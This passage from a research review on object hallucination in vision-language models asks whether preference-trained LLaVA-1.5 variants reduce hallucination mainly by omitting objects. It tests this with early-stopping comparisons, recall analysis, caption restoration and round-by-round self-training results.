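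The reason is that the aligned models use more words to name the same number of real objects. CSR's captions average 75 words, but the base model reaches the same recall in 49. Shortening the base model's captions from 90 words to 75 therefore removes few objects and few errors. The length curves in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* also show a small effect. LLaVA's CHAIRi rises by about 0.054 points per word, so writing 15 fewer words would lower it by only 0.8 points, compared with CSR's raw gain of 8.9.

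A limit on caption length can mislead in the opposite way when the model under test writes much less than the limit allows. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) modified 32 of the 1,024 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which determine how much each part of the image and the earlier text influences the next word. They looked for heads that gave the image less weight around hallucinated objects, then selected those that most affected the hallucinated words when switched off. They trained only the selected heads and added a rule that makes object words less probable when these heads give the image little weight.

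On 400 COCO photographs, CHAIRs fell from 37.0 to 23.0 percent. Recall also fell, from 78 to 70 percent, and the captions shrank from 61 words to 30. To test whether brevity explained the improvement, Sandhu and colleagues gave both models the same maximum number of tokens:

| Token limit | CHAIRs, base → modified | CHAIRi, base → modified | Words, base → modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% → 21.5% | 10.7% → 9.1% | 49.5 → 27.9 |
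| 80 | 36.5% → 23.0% | 13.8% → 9.6% | 60.8 → 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.2% → 21.5% | 17.9% → 9.2% | 84.2 → 43.7 |

The relative reduction in CHAIRs grows from 23 percent at the lowest length limit to 58 percent at the highest. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that the improvement does not come purely from cutting captions off, but they acknowledge that the lengths are not truly matched. At every limit, the modified model writes only about half as much as the base model.

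The same figures suggest that stopping the base model earlier could achieve most of the reduction in hallucination. The modified model's hallucination rate hardly changes with the token limit, so the gap grows because the base model makes more errors as it writes more. Cutting the base model off at 64 tokens instead of 128 lowers its CHAIRi from 17.9 to 10.7 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the modified model. The base model's 95 percent interval at 64 tokens, 8.6 to 12.7 percent, includes the modified model's score. The paper does not give recall at each limit, so it is unclear how the two would compare at equal coverage.

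The brevity probably comes partly from the training pairs, in which the preferred responses were COCO's short, human-written captions and the rejected ones were the model's own longer captions. The choice of heads also clearly affected hallucination. On 200 other photographs, training the selected heads lowered CHAIRs to 10.0 percent, while the same training on randomly chosen heads left it at 40.0 percent. However, the model could still have improved by naming fewer objects.

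### Matching a result without explaining it

A stopping share of 61 percent means that a much simpler change, stopping the base model earlier, would have achieved 61 percent of RLAIF-V's reduction in CHAIRi with the same loss of recall. It does not mean that earlier stopping caused 61 percent of RLAIF-V's improvement. Lee calls the share a reproduction ratio and makes no claim about what the training did.

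RLAIF-V names a third fewer kinds of object than the base model, and there is good evidence that stopping sooner is not the reason. When RLAIF-V scored the base model's captions, the log-probability it gave to stopping at the end of a sentence was 9.5 lower than the base model's, which makes stopping there more than 10,000 times less probable. CHAIR-DPO and CSR also write fairly long captions, and making them write more about COCO photographs brings back few of the missing objects.

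The base model can also do better than the early-stopping curve. When Lee asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe the COCO photographs briefly instead of in detail, CHAIRi fell from 14.39 to 11.46 percent, while recall fell only from 80.5 to 79.0 percent. At that recall, the curve gives a CHAIRi of 13.15 percent. The difference of 1.69 points could be due to chance (interval −0.63 to 3.48), but the brief prompt was also better on AMBER, by 0.83 points, with an interval that excludes zero (0.09 to 1.72).

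With the brief prompt, the base model's coverage on AMBER was 50.6 percent, close to RLAIF-V's 50.0, and it reproduced 31 percent of RLAIF-V's gain. Stopping early by adjusting the end token reproduced only 20 percent. The shares for early stopping may therefore understate how much of the gain the base model could reach without training. CHAIR-DPO and CSR cover too little of AMBER's images for a similar comparison.

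Another way of cutting captions reproduces somewhat less of the gain on COCO. It ends each of the base model's captions once it contains as many object mentions as the aligned model's caption of the same photograph. This reproduces 52 percent of the gain for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO and 57 percent for CSR. However, the comparison doesn't match recall, and it requires knowing what the aligned model wrote.

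All these shares come from one base model, one prompt for detailed captions and greedy decoding. Newer models that describe more of an image might have quite different shares.

### Does any model use the image more?

Some of RLAIF-V's gain remains at equal coverage on all three sets of images. Lee tested whether the remaining gain reflects a closer link between the words and the picture, using the base model's captions of the first 500 COCO photographs. Each aligned model assigned a probability to every object word in these captions, without writing any captions itself.

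For each mention of an object, d is the log-probability that the aligned model gives the first token of the object word, minus the log-probability that the base model gives it. The average d for real objects minus the average d for hallucinated objects measures how well the training separated real objects from hallucinated ones. Lee then repeated the measurement with the wrong photograph, which should remove most of the separation if it depends on what the image shows.

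| | Separation, correct photograph | Separation, wrong photograph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 4.21 | 0.85 | 3.36 (2.71 to 3.98) |
| CHAIR-DPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |
| CSR | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) |
| HA-DPO | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) |

With the correct photograph, and averaging on the log scale, RLAIF-V made hallucinated object words about 1,000 times less probable than the base model did, and real ones about 15 times less probable. Most of the gap between these two reductions disappeared with the wrong photograph, which is strong evidence that RLAIF-V's training taught it something about using the image.

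However, RLAIF-V may not extract more information from an image than the base model does. LLaVA-1.5-7B can often reject an invented object when asked about it directly, so the training may have taught RLAIF-V to use information the base model already had.

CHAIR-DPO separated real from hallucinated objects just as well with the wrong photograph as with the right one. It may have learned which words are often hallucinated after certain kinds of text, such as another piece of furniture at the end of a living room description. This could explain why it still hallucinates less than the base model at equal coverage without relying more on the image. But the test used only words from the base model's captions, and CHAIR-DPO might use the image differently in its own.

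## Were the dropped objects only guesses, and can they be recovered?

If the base model could barely detect an object, mentioning it was a guess, and readers may be better off without it. Yue and colleagues defend their own training this way, calling its small loss of recall a beneficial compromise because the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B is less likely to guess at uncertain content. One version of the training lowered hallucinated objects per caption from 0.90 to 0.63, while correct objects fell only from 2.45 to 2.40.

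Fazli and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model has become more faithful only if it makes fewer errors without giving less visual information. The two positions differ over real objects that the model had low confidence in, so it matters how many of the dropped objects were real and whether the model had any visual evidence for them.

### Training on details the model cannot see

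Some of the best evidence for omission comes from training a model to give more detail. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to imitate the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B's detailed descriptions of 10,000 images. The share of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER responses with a hallucination rose from 31.2 to 62.7 percent. Training it on its own descriptions left the share almost unchanged, so the extra training alone does not explain the rise.

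The paper attributes the result to a mismatch between the teacher's descriptions and the student's vision. In its example, the teacher, Qwen3-VL, identified a mouse near a laptop, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp. After training, the student, LLaVA-1.5, described the same room as having a mirror above the fireplace, a poster and a blue wall, none of which was there. It had learned to give as much detail as the teacher without being able to see that detail in the image.

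Much of the rise may come from naming more objects. AMBER's CHAIR score, the average share of false objects in a response, rose only from 7.6 to 9.2 percent. If every object were equally and independently likely to be false, these figures would fit about five objects per response before training and ten afterwards. The student ended up with about as many flawed responses as *SAVAA* found for Qwen3-VL-8B itself. Neither coverage nor length was reported for this experiment, and some of the added detail may have been correct.

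Still, the error rate per object rose. The trained model also did worse on POPE's yes/no questions than the original LLaVA-1.5, and its score kept falling as the researchers increased the training data from 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions. Imitating a model with better vision therefore seems to have made LLaVA-1.5 less accurate as well as more detailed.

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) tested omission more directly by removing details that a model could not see from training descriptions. A language model turned each description into questions, such as how many limousines were parked under a monorail track. The vision-language model then answered each question several times. If more than 20 percent of its answers to a question were wrong, another language model removed or simplified the corresponding detail, for example by changing "three limousines" to "vehicles".

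The team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on human-written descriptions, using either the originals or the edited versions. Human raters judged 33.4 percent of the model's statements false after training on the originals and 17.1 percent after training on the edited versions. However, the model trained on the edited versions also covered only 31.8 percent of the reference details, compared with 48.1 percent for the other, and its descriptions were half as long. The ratings cover only 20 images per model.

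A control experiment suggests that the choice of details to remove mattered little. The table shows automatic scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including a version trained on descriptions with details removed at random.

| Training descriptions | Statements that contradict the reference | Reference details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2% | 33.7% |
| Without details the model could not see | 33.7% | 25.8% |
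| Without randomly chosen details | 34.7% | 23.9% |

Removing details at random achieved more than 90% of the reduction in contradictions. Removing the details that the model couldn't detect instead reduced contradictions by only one more point and preserved about two more points of coverage. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on less detail, regardless of which details were removed.

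Coverage does not always fall, though. When the team trained TinyLLaVA, a smaller model, on machine-written descriptions edited in the same way, the share of false statements fell from 52.1 to 34.0 percent in the human ratings. Coverage stayed at about 41 percent.

### How many of the dropped objects were real?

Lee checked the objects that the base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, named but an aligned model left out of its caption of the same photograph. On the 500 held-out COCO photographs, 73.1 percent of all the kinds of object in the base model's captions were present. Among the kinds that the aligned model left out, the share was 38.5 percent for RLAIF-V, 39.3 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 41.8 percent for CSR.

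The aligned models did not drop objects at random, since random omission would have given a share close to 73 percent. But each of the three left out about 250 real objects that the base model had named, or one for every two photographs. These were 46 to 48 percent of the real objects the aligned captions missed.

The early-stopping training by Yue and colleagues dropped 337 to 367 objects from captions of 500 photographs, while each of Lee's aligned models dropped more than 600. That may be why a smaller share of its dropped objects, about 28 percent, were real.

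Whether a model should name an object with a 40 percent chance of being real depends on the reader. On average, naming ten such objects adds four real ones and six false ones. This is worthwhile only if the reader values a real object at least 1.5 times as much as they mind a false one. A blind reader who wants to know what is in a room might accept that trade, but someone who acts on the description without checking it probably would not.

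F1 sets a lower bar. If a set of captions names N distinct objects, C of them correctly, and the images contain A annotated objects, then adding k objects of which a share p is real gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{N + A} \quad\longrightarrow\quad F_1' = \frac{2(C + pk)}{N + k + A}$$

The new score is higher exactly when p is greater than F₁/2. The three aligned models have F1 scores of 74 to 77 percent on these photographs, so the threshold for p is about 37 to 38.5 percent. The dropped objects are real just often enough to reach it. This explains why F1 did not clearly differ between the base model and most of the aligned models, even though their captions differ considerably.

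The base model's probabilities for the dropped objects show whether it had any visual evidence for them. Lee compared these probabilities for real and false objects on the first 500 photographs. In a randomly chosen pair of one real and one false object, the real one had the higher probability about 68 percent of the time. When Lee swapped in the wrong photograph, this figure fell to between 52 and 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

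The base model therefore had some evidence from the photograph for the real objects and was not guessing from the text alone. That evidence was not enough to separate the real objects reliably from the false ones.

### Making the aligned models write longer

If the aligned models missed objects only because they stopped too soon, they should name those objects when made to continue. Lee tested this by subtracting up to 10 from the end-of-sequence token's score at every step, which divides the odds of stopping by up to about 22,000. This is the opposite of the change that made the base model stop earlier.

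The table shows how much recall each model regained at its best setting, among settings where fewer than 5 percent of captions reached the 512-token limit. The last two columns cover the first 500 COCO photographs.

| | Recall lost on COCO | Share regained on COCO | Share of lost Cover regained on AMBER | Kinds of object per caption | Added mentions that name a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
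| RLAIF-V | 12.3 points | 2% | 17% | 2.16 → 2.17 | 6 of 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 15.2 points | 9% | 24% | 2.06 → 2.13 | 38 of 989 |
| CSR | 14.7 points | 4% | 8% | 2.17 → 2.21 | 19 of 529 |
| HA-DPO | 4.5 points | 58% | 76% | 2.83 → 3.04 | 101 of 1,224 |

RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR regained almost none of the lost recall on COCO. CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, but 94 to 96 percent of the object mentions the three models added were of kinds already named. In one case, RLAIF-V added a sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake to a caption that already mentioned the people and the cake. Some repeated mentions may refer to a different object of the same kind, such as a second chair, which recall does not measure.

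The larger shares on AMBER are small in absolute terms. RLAIF-V had lost only 1.6 points of Cover there, so 17 percent of the loss is about 0.3 points.

HA-DPO had lost much less recall to begin with, and it came within half a point of the base model's recall when Lee suppressed the end token further, but by then 61 percent of its captions had reached the length limit. Its CHAIRi was still 1.71 points below the base model's, but its distinct-object hallucination rate was 1.18 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The apparent improvement in CHAIRi came from repetition, as 83 percent of HA-DPO's object mentions at that setting repeated an earlier one, up from 60 percent.

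For the other three models, the base model's captions included far more of the missing objects than the aligned models added when pushed to continue. On the first COCO set, the base model's captions included 47 or 48 percent of the real objects that each aligned model had missed. Even with the strongest push to continue, RLAIF-V and CSR added only 2 percent of them, and CHAIR-DPO added 13 percent.

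The aligned models may still be able to name these objects. In Lee's test on the base model's captions, described earlier, CHAIR-DPO and CSR gave real objects almost the same probability as the base model did. They may omit an object from their own captions because the wording differs and never reaches a point where the object is a likely next word. But the test averaged over all real objects, including obvious ones, so the result may not hold for small or half-hidden ones.

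In that test, RLAIF-V made even the words for objects that were in the image much less probable. A longer caption has more room for these words, but the model is still unlikely to use them. A different instruction, such as to list small background objects, might recover more of them.

### Restoring objects from the base model's caption

Since the base model's captions still contain many of the missing objects, Lee tried adding them back without any training. The method, base-guided restoration, works as follows:

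1. The base model and the aligned model each describe the image.
2. A program lists the kinds of object that only the base model named.
3. Each object's score is the log-probability that the base model gave to the first token of its name when it first mentioned the object.
4. If the score is above a threshold τ, the program adds the sentence "There is also a … in the image." to the aligned model's caption.

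For one photograph, CHAIR-DPO named a person and a bicycle, and it named no other kinds of object when made to write 50 more words. The base model had also named a handbag and a motorcycle, and restoration correctly added both. The handbag's score was −0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 64 percent.

Lee chose a threshold for each aligned model on the first COCO set so that the restored captions would match the base model's recall. The thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 28 percent for RLAIF-V, 18 percent for CHAIR-DPO and 20 percent for CSR. Lee then applied them unchanged to the held-out photographs, with these results:

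| | Recall | Distinct-object hallucination rate | Points below the base model's rate | Objects added | Share of these that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 80.1% | 26.9% | | | |
| RLAIF-V | 66.4% → 79.2% | 8.4% → 21.6% | 5.2 (3.9 to 6.6) | 444 | 44.8% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% → 79.5% | 7.6% → 25.0% | 1.9 (1.0 to 2.8) | 565 | 41.4% |
| CSR | 64.7% → 79.7% | 12.2% → 25.8% | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.1) | 527 | 44.6% |
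| HA-DPO | 76.3% → 79.5% | 20.9% → 23.9% | 2.9 (1.5 to 4.5) | 125 | 40.0% |

With the added objects, all four models came within one point of the base model's recall and still had a lower hallucination rate. But more than half of the added objects were false, and most of the reduction in hallucination disappeared. For CHAIR-DPO, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 15.2 percent to 52.4 percent, close to the base model's 55.2 percent. The restored captions have a slightly lower error rate than the base model's only because the aligned captions had so few errors before the objects were added.

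For the photograph of a truck described earlier, in which RLAIF-V named no COCO objects, restoration recovered the truck but also brought back a car and a fire hydrant that the base model had invented. The base model had given each invented object a probability of about 30 percent, just above the threshold.

The confidence score selects real objects better than chance. When Lee added base-model objects at random, recall was similar to that of restoration, but the hallucination rate was 3.8 points higher for RLAIF-V and 1.6 points higher for CHAIR-DPO and CSR. Adding every available object raised the rate above the base model's in all three cases.

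Restoration depends on the accuracy of the aligned caption as well as on confidence. Lee also tried removing low-confidence objects from the base model's captions, without using an aligned model. At a recall halfway between those of the base and aligned models, this did worse than stopping the base model earlier.

The method looks less useful when the restored captions are compared with the base model at equal recall. The restored captions fall slightly short of the base model's full recall, and stopping the base model a little earlier to match them removes many of its errors. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's restored captions have a distinct-object hallucination rate 3.1 points lower than the base model's, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.2. CHAIR-DPO and CSR show no clear advantage.

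Partial restoration gives a better result. Lee also tested a stricter threshold, again chosen on the first COCO set, that aimed for a recall halfway between the two models:

| | Recall after partial restoration | Distinct-object hallucination rate | Base model's rate at the same recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 72.3% | 12.1% | 17.5% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 70.6% | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| CSR | 71.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |

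The advantage over the base model is clear for RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO but could be due to chance for CSR. These captions recover about two fifths of the lost recall while keeping most of the reduction in hallucination.

The remaining objects are harder to recover. When Lee lowered RLAIF-V's probability threshold from 45 to 28 percent, restoration added 181 more objects, but only about 35 percent of them were real. That was too few to maintain F1, which fell from 79.3 to 78.8 percent.

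Lee fixed the thresholds and the criterion for success before generating the held-out captions, but added most of the controls afterwards. Restoration also requires running two models on every image, and the sentences it adds all have the same form. Lee does not claim that the resulting captions read well.

### Real objects that neither caption mentions

Restoration cannot recover roughly half of the missed objects, because the base model also left them out. The model may still have detected some of these. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Two Causes, Not One* that a model often picks up an object's visual features but has too little confidence in them to report the object. In one example, a person is holding a spoon, but the tested model answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon. Parts of the model that usually locate objects still gave the most weight to the correct area of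 the image.

This doesn't prove that the model had recognised a spoon, because it could have focused on the right place without identifying what was there. When Si and colleagues strengthened the model's attention to such areas, it said "yes" more often whether or not the object was present. Increasing its confidence alone would therefore add false objects too.

Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *PatchGate*, provide stronger evidence that LLaVA-1.5-7B holds information about objects it does not mention. The model divides an image into 576 patches and processes them through 32 layers. At each patch p and each of the last 11 layers ℓ, the team converted the model's internal values into a probability q for every word in its vocabulary, before it had written any text. The evidence for an object c is the highest probability found anywhere:

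$$\text{evidence}(c) = \max_{p,\,\ell}\; q_p^{(\ell)}(c)$$

The method ranks the objects by this score and keeps those above a large gap in the ranking. As the model writes, the method raises the scores of the words for these objects until the caption mentions them, and lowers the scores of object words with little evidence.

On AMBER, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's Cover from 49.4 to 56.0 percent and lowered its CHAIR score from 7.5 to 6.6 percent. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 31.4 to 34.3 percent, which can happen when a model names more objects. The method uses no outside detector or further training, so the information behind the additional correct objects must already have been in the model.

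Ko and colleagues' results show that when a model omits an object, this is only weak evidence that the model could not detect it. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training, so the results don't show whether the same method would recover the objects that an aligned model drops.

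## Do later rounds of self-training gain mainly by losing detail?

OSCAR and CSR repeat their training for several rounds, and hallucination usually falls further with each one. Neither method rewards covering more of the image, so each round could also remove a little more detail. If this is the main reason later rounds help, each drop in hallucination after the first round should come with a drop in coverage large enough to explain most of the improvement.

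Testing this requires measuring the model's hallucination rate and coverage after every round, on the same images with the same prompt. If hallucination keeps falling while coverage holds steady, the later gains must come from something other than lost detail. Falling coverage would fit the hypothesis but not prove it, because hallucination might have fallen by more than the lost objects can explain.

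An early-stopping curve could answer this question if it started from the previous round's model instead of the base model. If the round-one model, stopped early enough to match the round-two model's coverage, hallucinated just as little, then stopping earlier could have achieved the same result as round two. Lee drew the curves from the base model and tested one released version of each aligned model, so those results can't distinguish the effects of different rounds.

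### OSCAR round by round

The most useful figures come from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, which reports AMBER scores for OSCAR after each of three rounds. Brackets show the change from the row above, in percentage points.

| | Cover | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Round 1 | 46.0% (−3.6) | 22.1% (−9.1) |
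| Round 2 | 45.4% (−0.6) | 19.4% (−2.7) |
| Round 3 | 45.7% (+0.3) | 17.2% (−2.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (base) | 50.9% | 30.3% |
| Round 1 | 45.8% (−5.1) | 13.3% (−17.0) |
| Round 2 | 48.7% (+2.9) | 9.9% (−3.4) |
| Round 3 | 47.6% (−1.1) | 8.0% (−1.9) |

Nearly all of the 7B model's coverage loss came in the first round, along with about two thirds of its reduction in hallucination. Over the next two rounds, the share of flawed responses fell by another 4.9 points while coverage fell by only 0.3. The 13B model regained more than half of its lost coverage in the second round and then lost a little again. Compared with the first round, its final coverage was 1.8 points higher and its share of flawed responses was 5.3 points lower.

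Coverage and hallucination fell together in only two of the four later rounds, and the coverage losses in those two were small. The changes in single rounds are uncertain, since two points on AMBER amount to about 20 of its 1,004 responses and the paper reports no confidence intervals. Across the rounds after the first, the number of responses with hallucinations fell by about 50 for each model, which is harder to attribute to chance.

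Lee's early-stopping curve gives a rough idea of how much of the 7B model's improvement the lost coverage could explain. On AMBER, the base model's CHAIR score is 7.5 percent at its normal Cover of 51.8 percent. When it stops earlier, the score falls to about 6.6 percent at a Cover of 50.0, 4.7 at 46.6 and 4.3 at 45.1. Drawing straight lines between these points gives the improvement to expect from stopping earlier at each of OSCAR's coverage losses:

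| | Cover lost since the base model | Fall in OSCAR's CHAIR score | Fall expected from stopping earlier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| After round 2 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| After round 3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

By this estimate, stopping the base model earlier would have matched almost all of the first round's improvement in CHAIR. The improvement that earlier stopping can't match came later, mostly in round three, which is close to the opposite of the hypothesis. The estimate is crude because the two papers measured different coverage for the same base model, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

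### Did OSCAR preserve descriptive richness?

The *Online Self-Calibration* paper says that reducing hallucination "does not compromise response quality or descriptive richness." Its evidence is MM-Vet, a benchmark that tests combinations of six vision and language skills. Over the three rounds, the 7B model's score rose from 32.5 to 34.6, while the 13B model's fell from 37.6 to 36.5, with a low of 35.6 after round two.

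Cover measures how many of the objects in an image a description names, which MM-Vet does not. It was 3.9 points lower than at the start for the 7B model and 3.3 points lower for the 13B model. The 13B model's MM-Vet score was lowest in the round that raised its Cover, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. The figures support a narrower claim, that OSCAR's later rounds caused little further loss of object coverage on AMBER.

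The paper's example shows what the overall loss of detail can look like. For a photograph of a man at a dining table, LLaVA-1.5's description named 12 of COCO's categories, including a fork, a book, a couch and a backpack, but many of the objects it mentioned were not there. OSCAR's description named six categories and ended by saying that the scene includes "everyday objects and personal items," which is almost certainly true but tells the reader very little.

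### CSR's captions keep their length

Zhou and colleagues ran CSR for five rounds in a supplementary experiment, two more than in their main results. They measured hallucination in captions of 500 COCO photographs and reported the captions' average length but not their coverage.

| | 7B: CHAIRs | 7B: CHAIRi | 7B: words | 13B: CHAIRs | 13B: CHAIRi | 13B: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.8% | 14.9% | 89 | 48.3% | 14.1% | 90 |
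| Round 1 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 81 | 36.0% | 9.0% | 99 |
| Round 2 | 23.0% | 6.1% | 83 | 36.0% | 7.8% | 105 |
| Round 3 | 21.0% | 6.0% | 83 | 28.0% | 7.3% | 108 |
| Round 4 | 19.0% | 5.9% | 81 | 27.4% | 7.4% | 112 |
| Round 5 | 18.3% | 5.4% | 82 | 28.0% | 7.3% | 102 |

The 7B model's CHAIRs fell by 22.2 points in the first round and by 8.3 points in the next four combined. Its captions became about eight words shorter in the first round and then stayed at 81 to 83 words. The 13B model improved mainly in rounds one and three, and its captions grew longer than the base model's.

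CSR's later rounds may have lost detail even though length stayed stable. The released CSR model that Lee tested had about 15 points lower recall on COCO than the base model, although its captions were only a sixth shorter. *CHiP* (2025), which presents another preference-training method, similarly reports that the method lowered LLaVA's coverage on AMBER while output length stayed about the same. In a manual check, the trained model tended to leave out ambiguous or uncertain objects and attributes.

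CSR's 13B results may show the same pattern. In round two, the share of captions with a hallucinated object (CHAIRs) stayed at 36.0 percent, while the share of object mentions that were hallucinated (CHAIRi) fell from 9.0 to 7.8 percent. The captions also grew by six words. Additional mentions of real objects would lower CHAIRi, whether they named new objects or repeated earlier ones. Counting distinct objects would distinguish the two.

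One example from Zhou and colleagues shows how a caption can stay long while mentioning fewer objects. The 13B base model described two girls and their mother on a street with benches, umbrellas, a clock and a handbag, but no animal. After round one, it described a family feeding a large brown animal at a petting zoo, with a bench behind them. After rounds two and three, it named only the people and the animal, and the rest of the caption described the people's clothing and how memorable and educational the visit seemed. The training evidently corrected the main subject of the picture. Zhou and colleagues chose the example to show fewer hallucinations, so it can't show how often later rounds drop real objects.

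Lee's recall figure describes one released model, so it doesn't show when the loss occurred. CSR's whole loss could have come in the first round, as nearly all of OSCAR's did on AMBER, or a few points at a time.

### Other methods with several rounds

Neither RLAIF-V nor SIMA helps to separate early losses of detail from late ones. RLAIF-V ran for four rounds, and Lee found a large loss of recall in the final 7B model, but Yu and colleagues report only the results after the last round. They also use only the yes/no part of AMBER, which has no coverage score. For SIMA, the *Online Self-Calibration* paper lists a single coverage figure.

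The most likely case of a later round losing detail is in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). Yu, Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. In the first, the preferred responses were reference answers from existing datasets. In the second, the model wrote five responses to each prompt. The response that a separate classifier rated least likely to contain a hallucination was used as the preferred one, and the response it rated most likely to contain one was used as the rejected one.

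| | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 55.0% | 16.0% |
| After round 1 | 48.7% | 14.6% |
| After round 2 | 12.3% | 3.0% |

About 85 percent of the reduction in CHAIRs came in round two. Over both rounds, AMBER's Cover fell from 51.6 to 48.6 percent. Yu, Xu and colleagues don't give Cover after round one, but they say this round made responses much longer, as intended. Longer responses usually cover more, so most of the drop in Cover probably came in round two.

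However, this isn't quite what the hypothesis predicts. Round two was the first in which the model learned from preferences between its own responses, so it corresponds more closely to OSCAR's first round than to its second. The case instead fits a pattern in which coverage drops when a model first trains on its own captions. The case also relies on an outside classifier that looks only for hallucinations, so a response that omits half of the picture can still be preferred.

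A second round can also add detail. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward that penalises omissions as well as errors. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption and the image, and lowers the score when the caption leaves out something in the image. For the second round, they used the trained model to write better references and started training again from the original model.

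| | Recall (DecapBench) | Precision (DecapBench) | Coverage (CapMAS) | Factuality (CapMAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 55.6 | 82.7 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| First version | 58.8 | 87.8 | 74.0 | 81.5 |
| Second version | 60.9 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 |

The second version covered more than the first on both caption benchmarks. It was more accurate on CapMAS but slightly less precise on DecapBench. Because it was trained from the base model again, it could not inherit any loss of detail through the first version's weights. The comparison shows that repeated training can increase detail under a suitable reward, but it is weaker evidence about loops that keep training the same model.

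### What AMBER may miss

The main evidence against the hypothesis is OSCAR's stable coverage in later rounds, and it comes entirely from AMBER. Losses can be much smaller on AMBER than on COCO. RLAIF-V lost 12.1 points of recall on COCO but only 1.8 points of Cover on AMBER, a ratio of almost seven to one. The ratio was about three to one for CHAIR-DPO and about two to one for CSR. These ratios vary too much to estimate OSCAR's change in recall on COCO from its AMBER figures.

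AMBER's Cover score can also stay the same while the objects described change. Suppose a model names five of ten annotated objects in a kitchen. If training makes it mention the floor instead of the cup, Cover is still 50 percent, but COCO recall would fall because COCO has a category for cups and none for floors. The 13B model's recovery in round two could partly reflect such changes, although the paper doesn't break the results down by object type.

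This possibility matters more for OSCAR than for most methods because its gate checks captions only against COCO's categories. A caption that mentions a cup that isn't in the photograph loses its second reward, but a nonexistent carpet doesn't stop a caption from passing the gate. Training therefore most strongly favors leaving out the objects that COCO recall would count. The largest improvement in any of OSCAR's later rounds also occurred on COCO photographs, where the 13B model's CHAIRs fell from 16.4 percent after round one to 7.8 percent after round two. Without recall for those photographs, it is impossible to tell how much of that improvement came from omission.

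AMBER doesn't always understate the loss. In the tests described earlier, Qwen3-VL-4B lost more coverage on AMBER than on COCO. Measuring coverage on both benchmarks after each round would be safest.

### Why losses might compound

In OSCAR and CSR, the reference model for each round is the model from the round before. The penalty for moving away from the reference therefore limits how far the model can drift in one round, but not in total.

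A short calculation shows what this could do. If a score r stayed the same and a round of training reached its ideal result, the new model would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_t is the model after round t. Repeating this for T rounds gives

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

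Three rounds at OSCAR's β of 0.1 would then have the same effect as one round at a β of about 0.033. In the CHAIR-DPO experiments, lowering β on a fixed set of pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's coverage, so a self-training loop that followed this formula would probably keep losing detail.

Suppose the model is equally likely to write two captions that differ only in whether they mention a doubtful spoon, and the one with the spoon scores 0.1 lower on average. At a β of 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of mentioning the spoon by about 0.37. The probability of choosing the caption with the spoon over the other would fall from 50 percent to 27, then 12, then 5 percent over three rounds. This would happen even if the spoon is real in many of the photographs.

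A judge that became stricter from round to round would make this loss of detail worse. The self-checking method in *CLOSE* involves no training, but it shows how sharply stricter checking can reduce coverage. When LLaVA-1.5-7B applied the strictest setting to its own captions instead of a lenient one, coverage on COCO fell from 76.4 to 53.3 percent and F1 from 83.6 to 69.3. The captions became only about 15 percent shorter, so their length would again have been a poor indicator of how much detail was lost.

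### Why they might level off

OSCAR's coverage did not keep falling as the formula suggests, possibly because errors become rarer and leave less to learn from. The classifier method of Yu, Xu and colleagues, for instance, discards any prompt whose five responses all contain a hallucination or all contain none. If each response independently has a 50 percent chance of containing a hallucination, about 94 percent of prompts remain usable, compared with 41 percent if the chance is 10 percent.

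OSCAR doesn't discard prompts in this way, and its search yields about 120,000 pairs in every round. But if most candidate captions already pass the gate, the differences between them depend more on the model's own check and quality rating. Neither directly favours a caption that names fewer real objects, although the check might reject some doubtful ones.

Zhou and colleagues found that the average CLIP scores of CSR's preferred and rejected captions rose over the rounds and moved closer together. They argue that harder comparisons strengthen the learning. But when two captions score almost the same, small errors in the score are more likely to decide which one is preferred, so the training signal may weaken instead. CSR also uses the same images and prompts in every round, which limits what later rounds can add.

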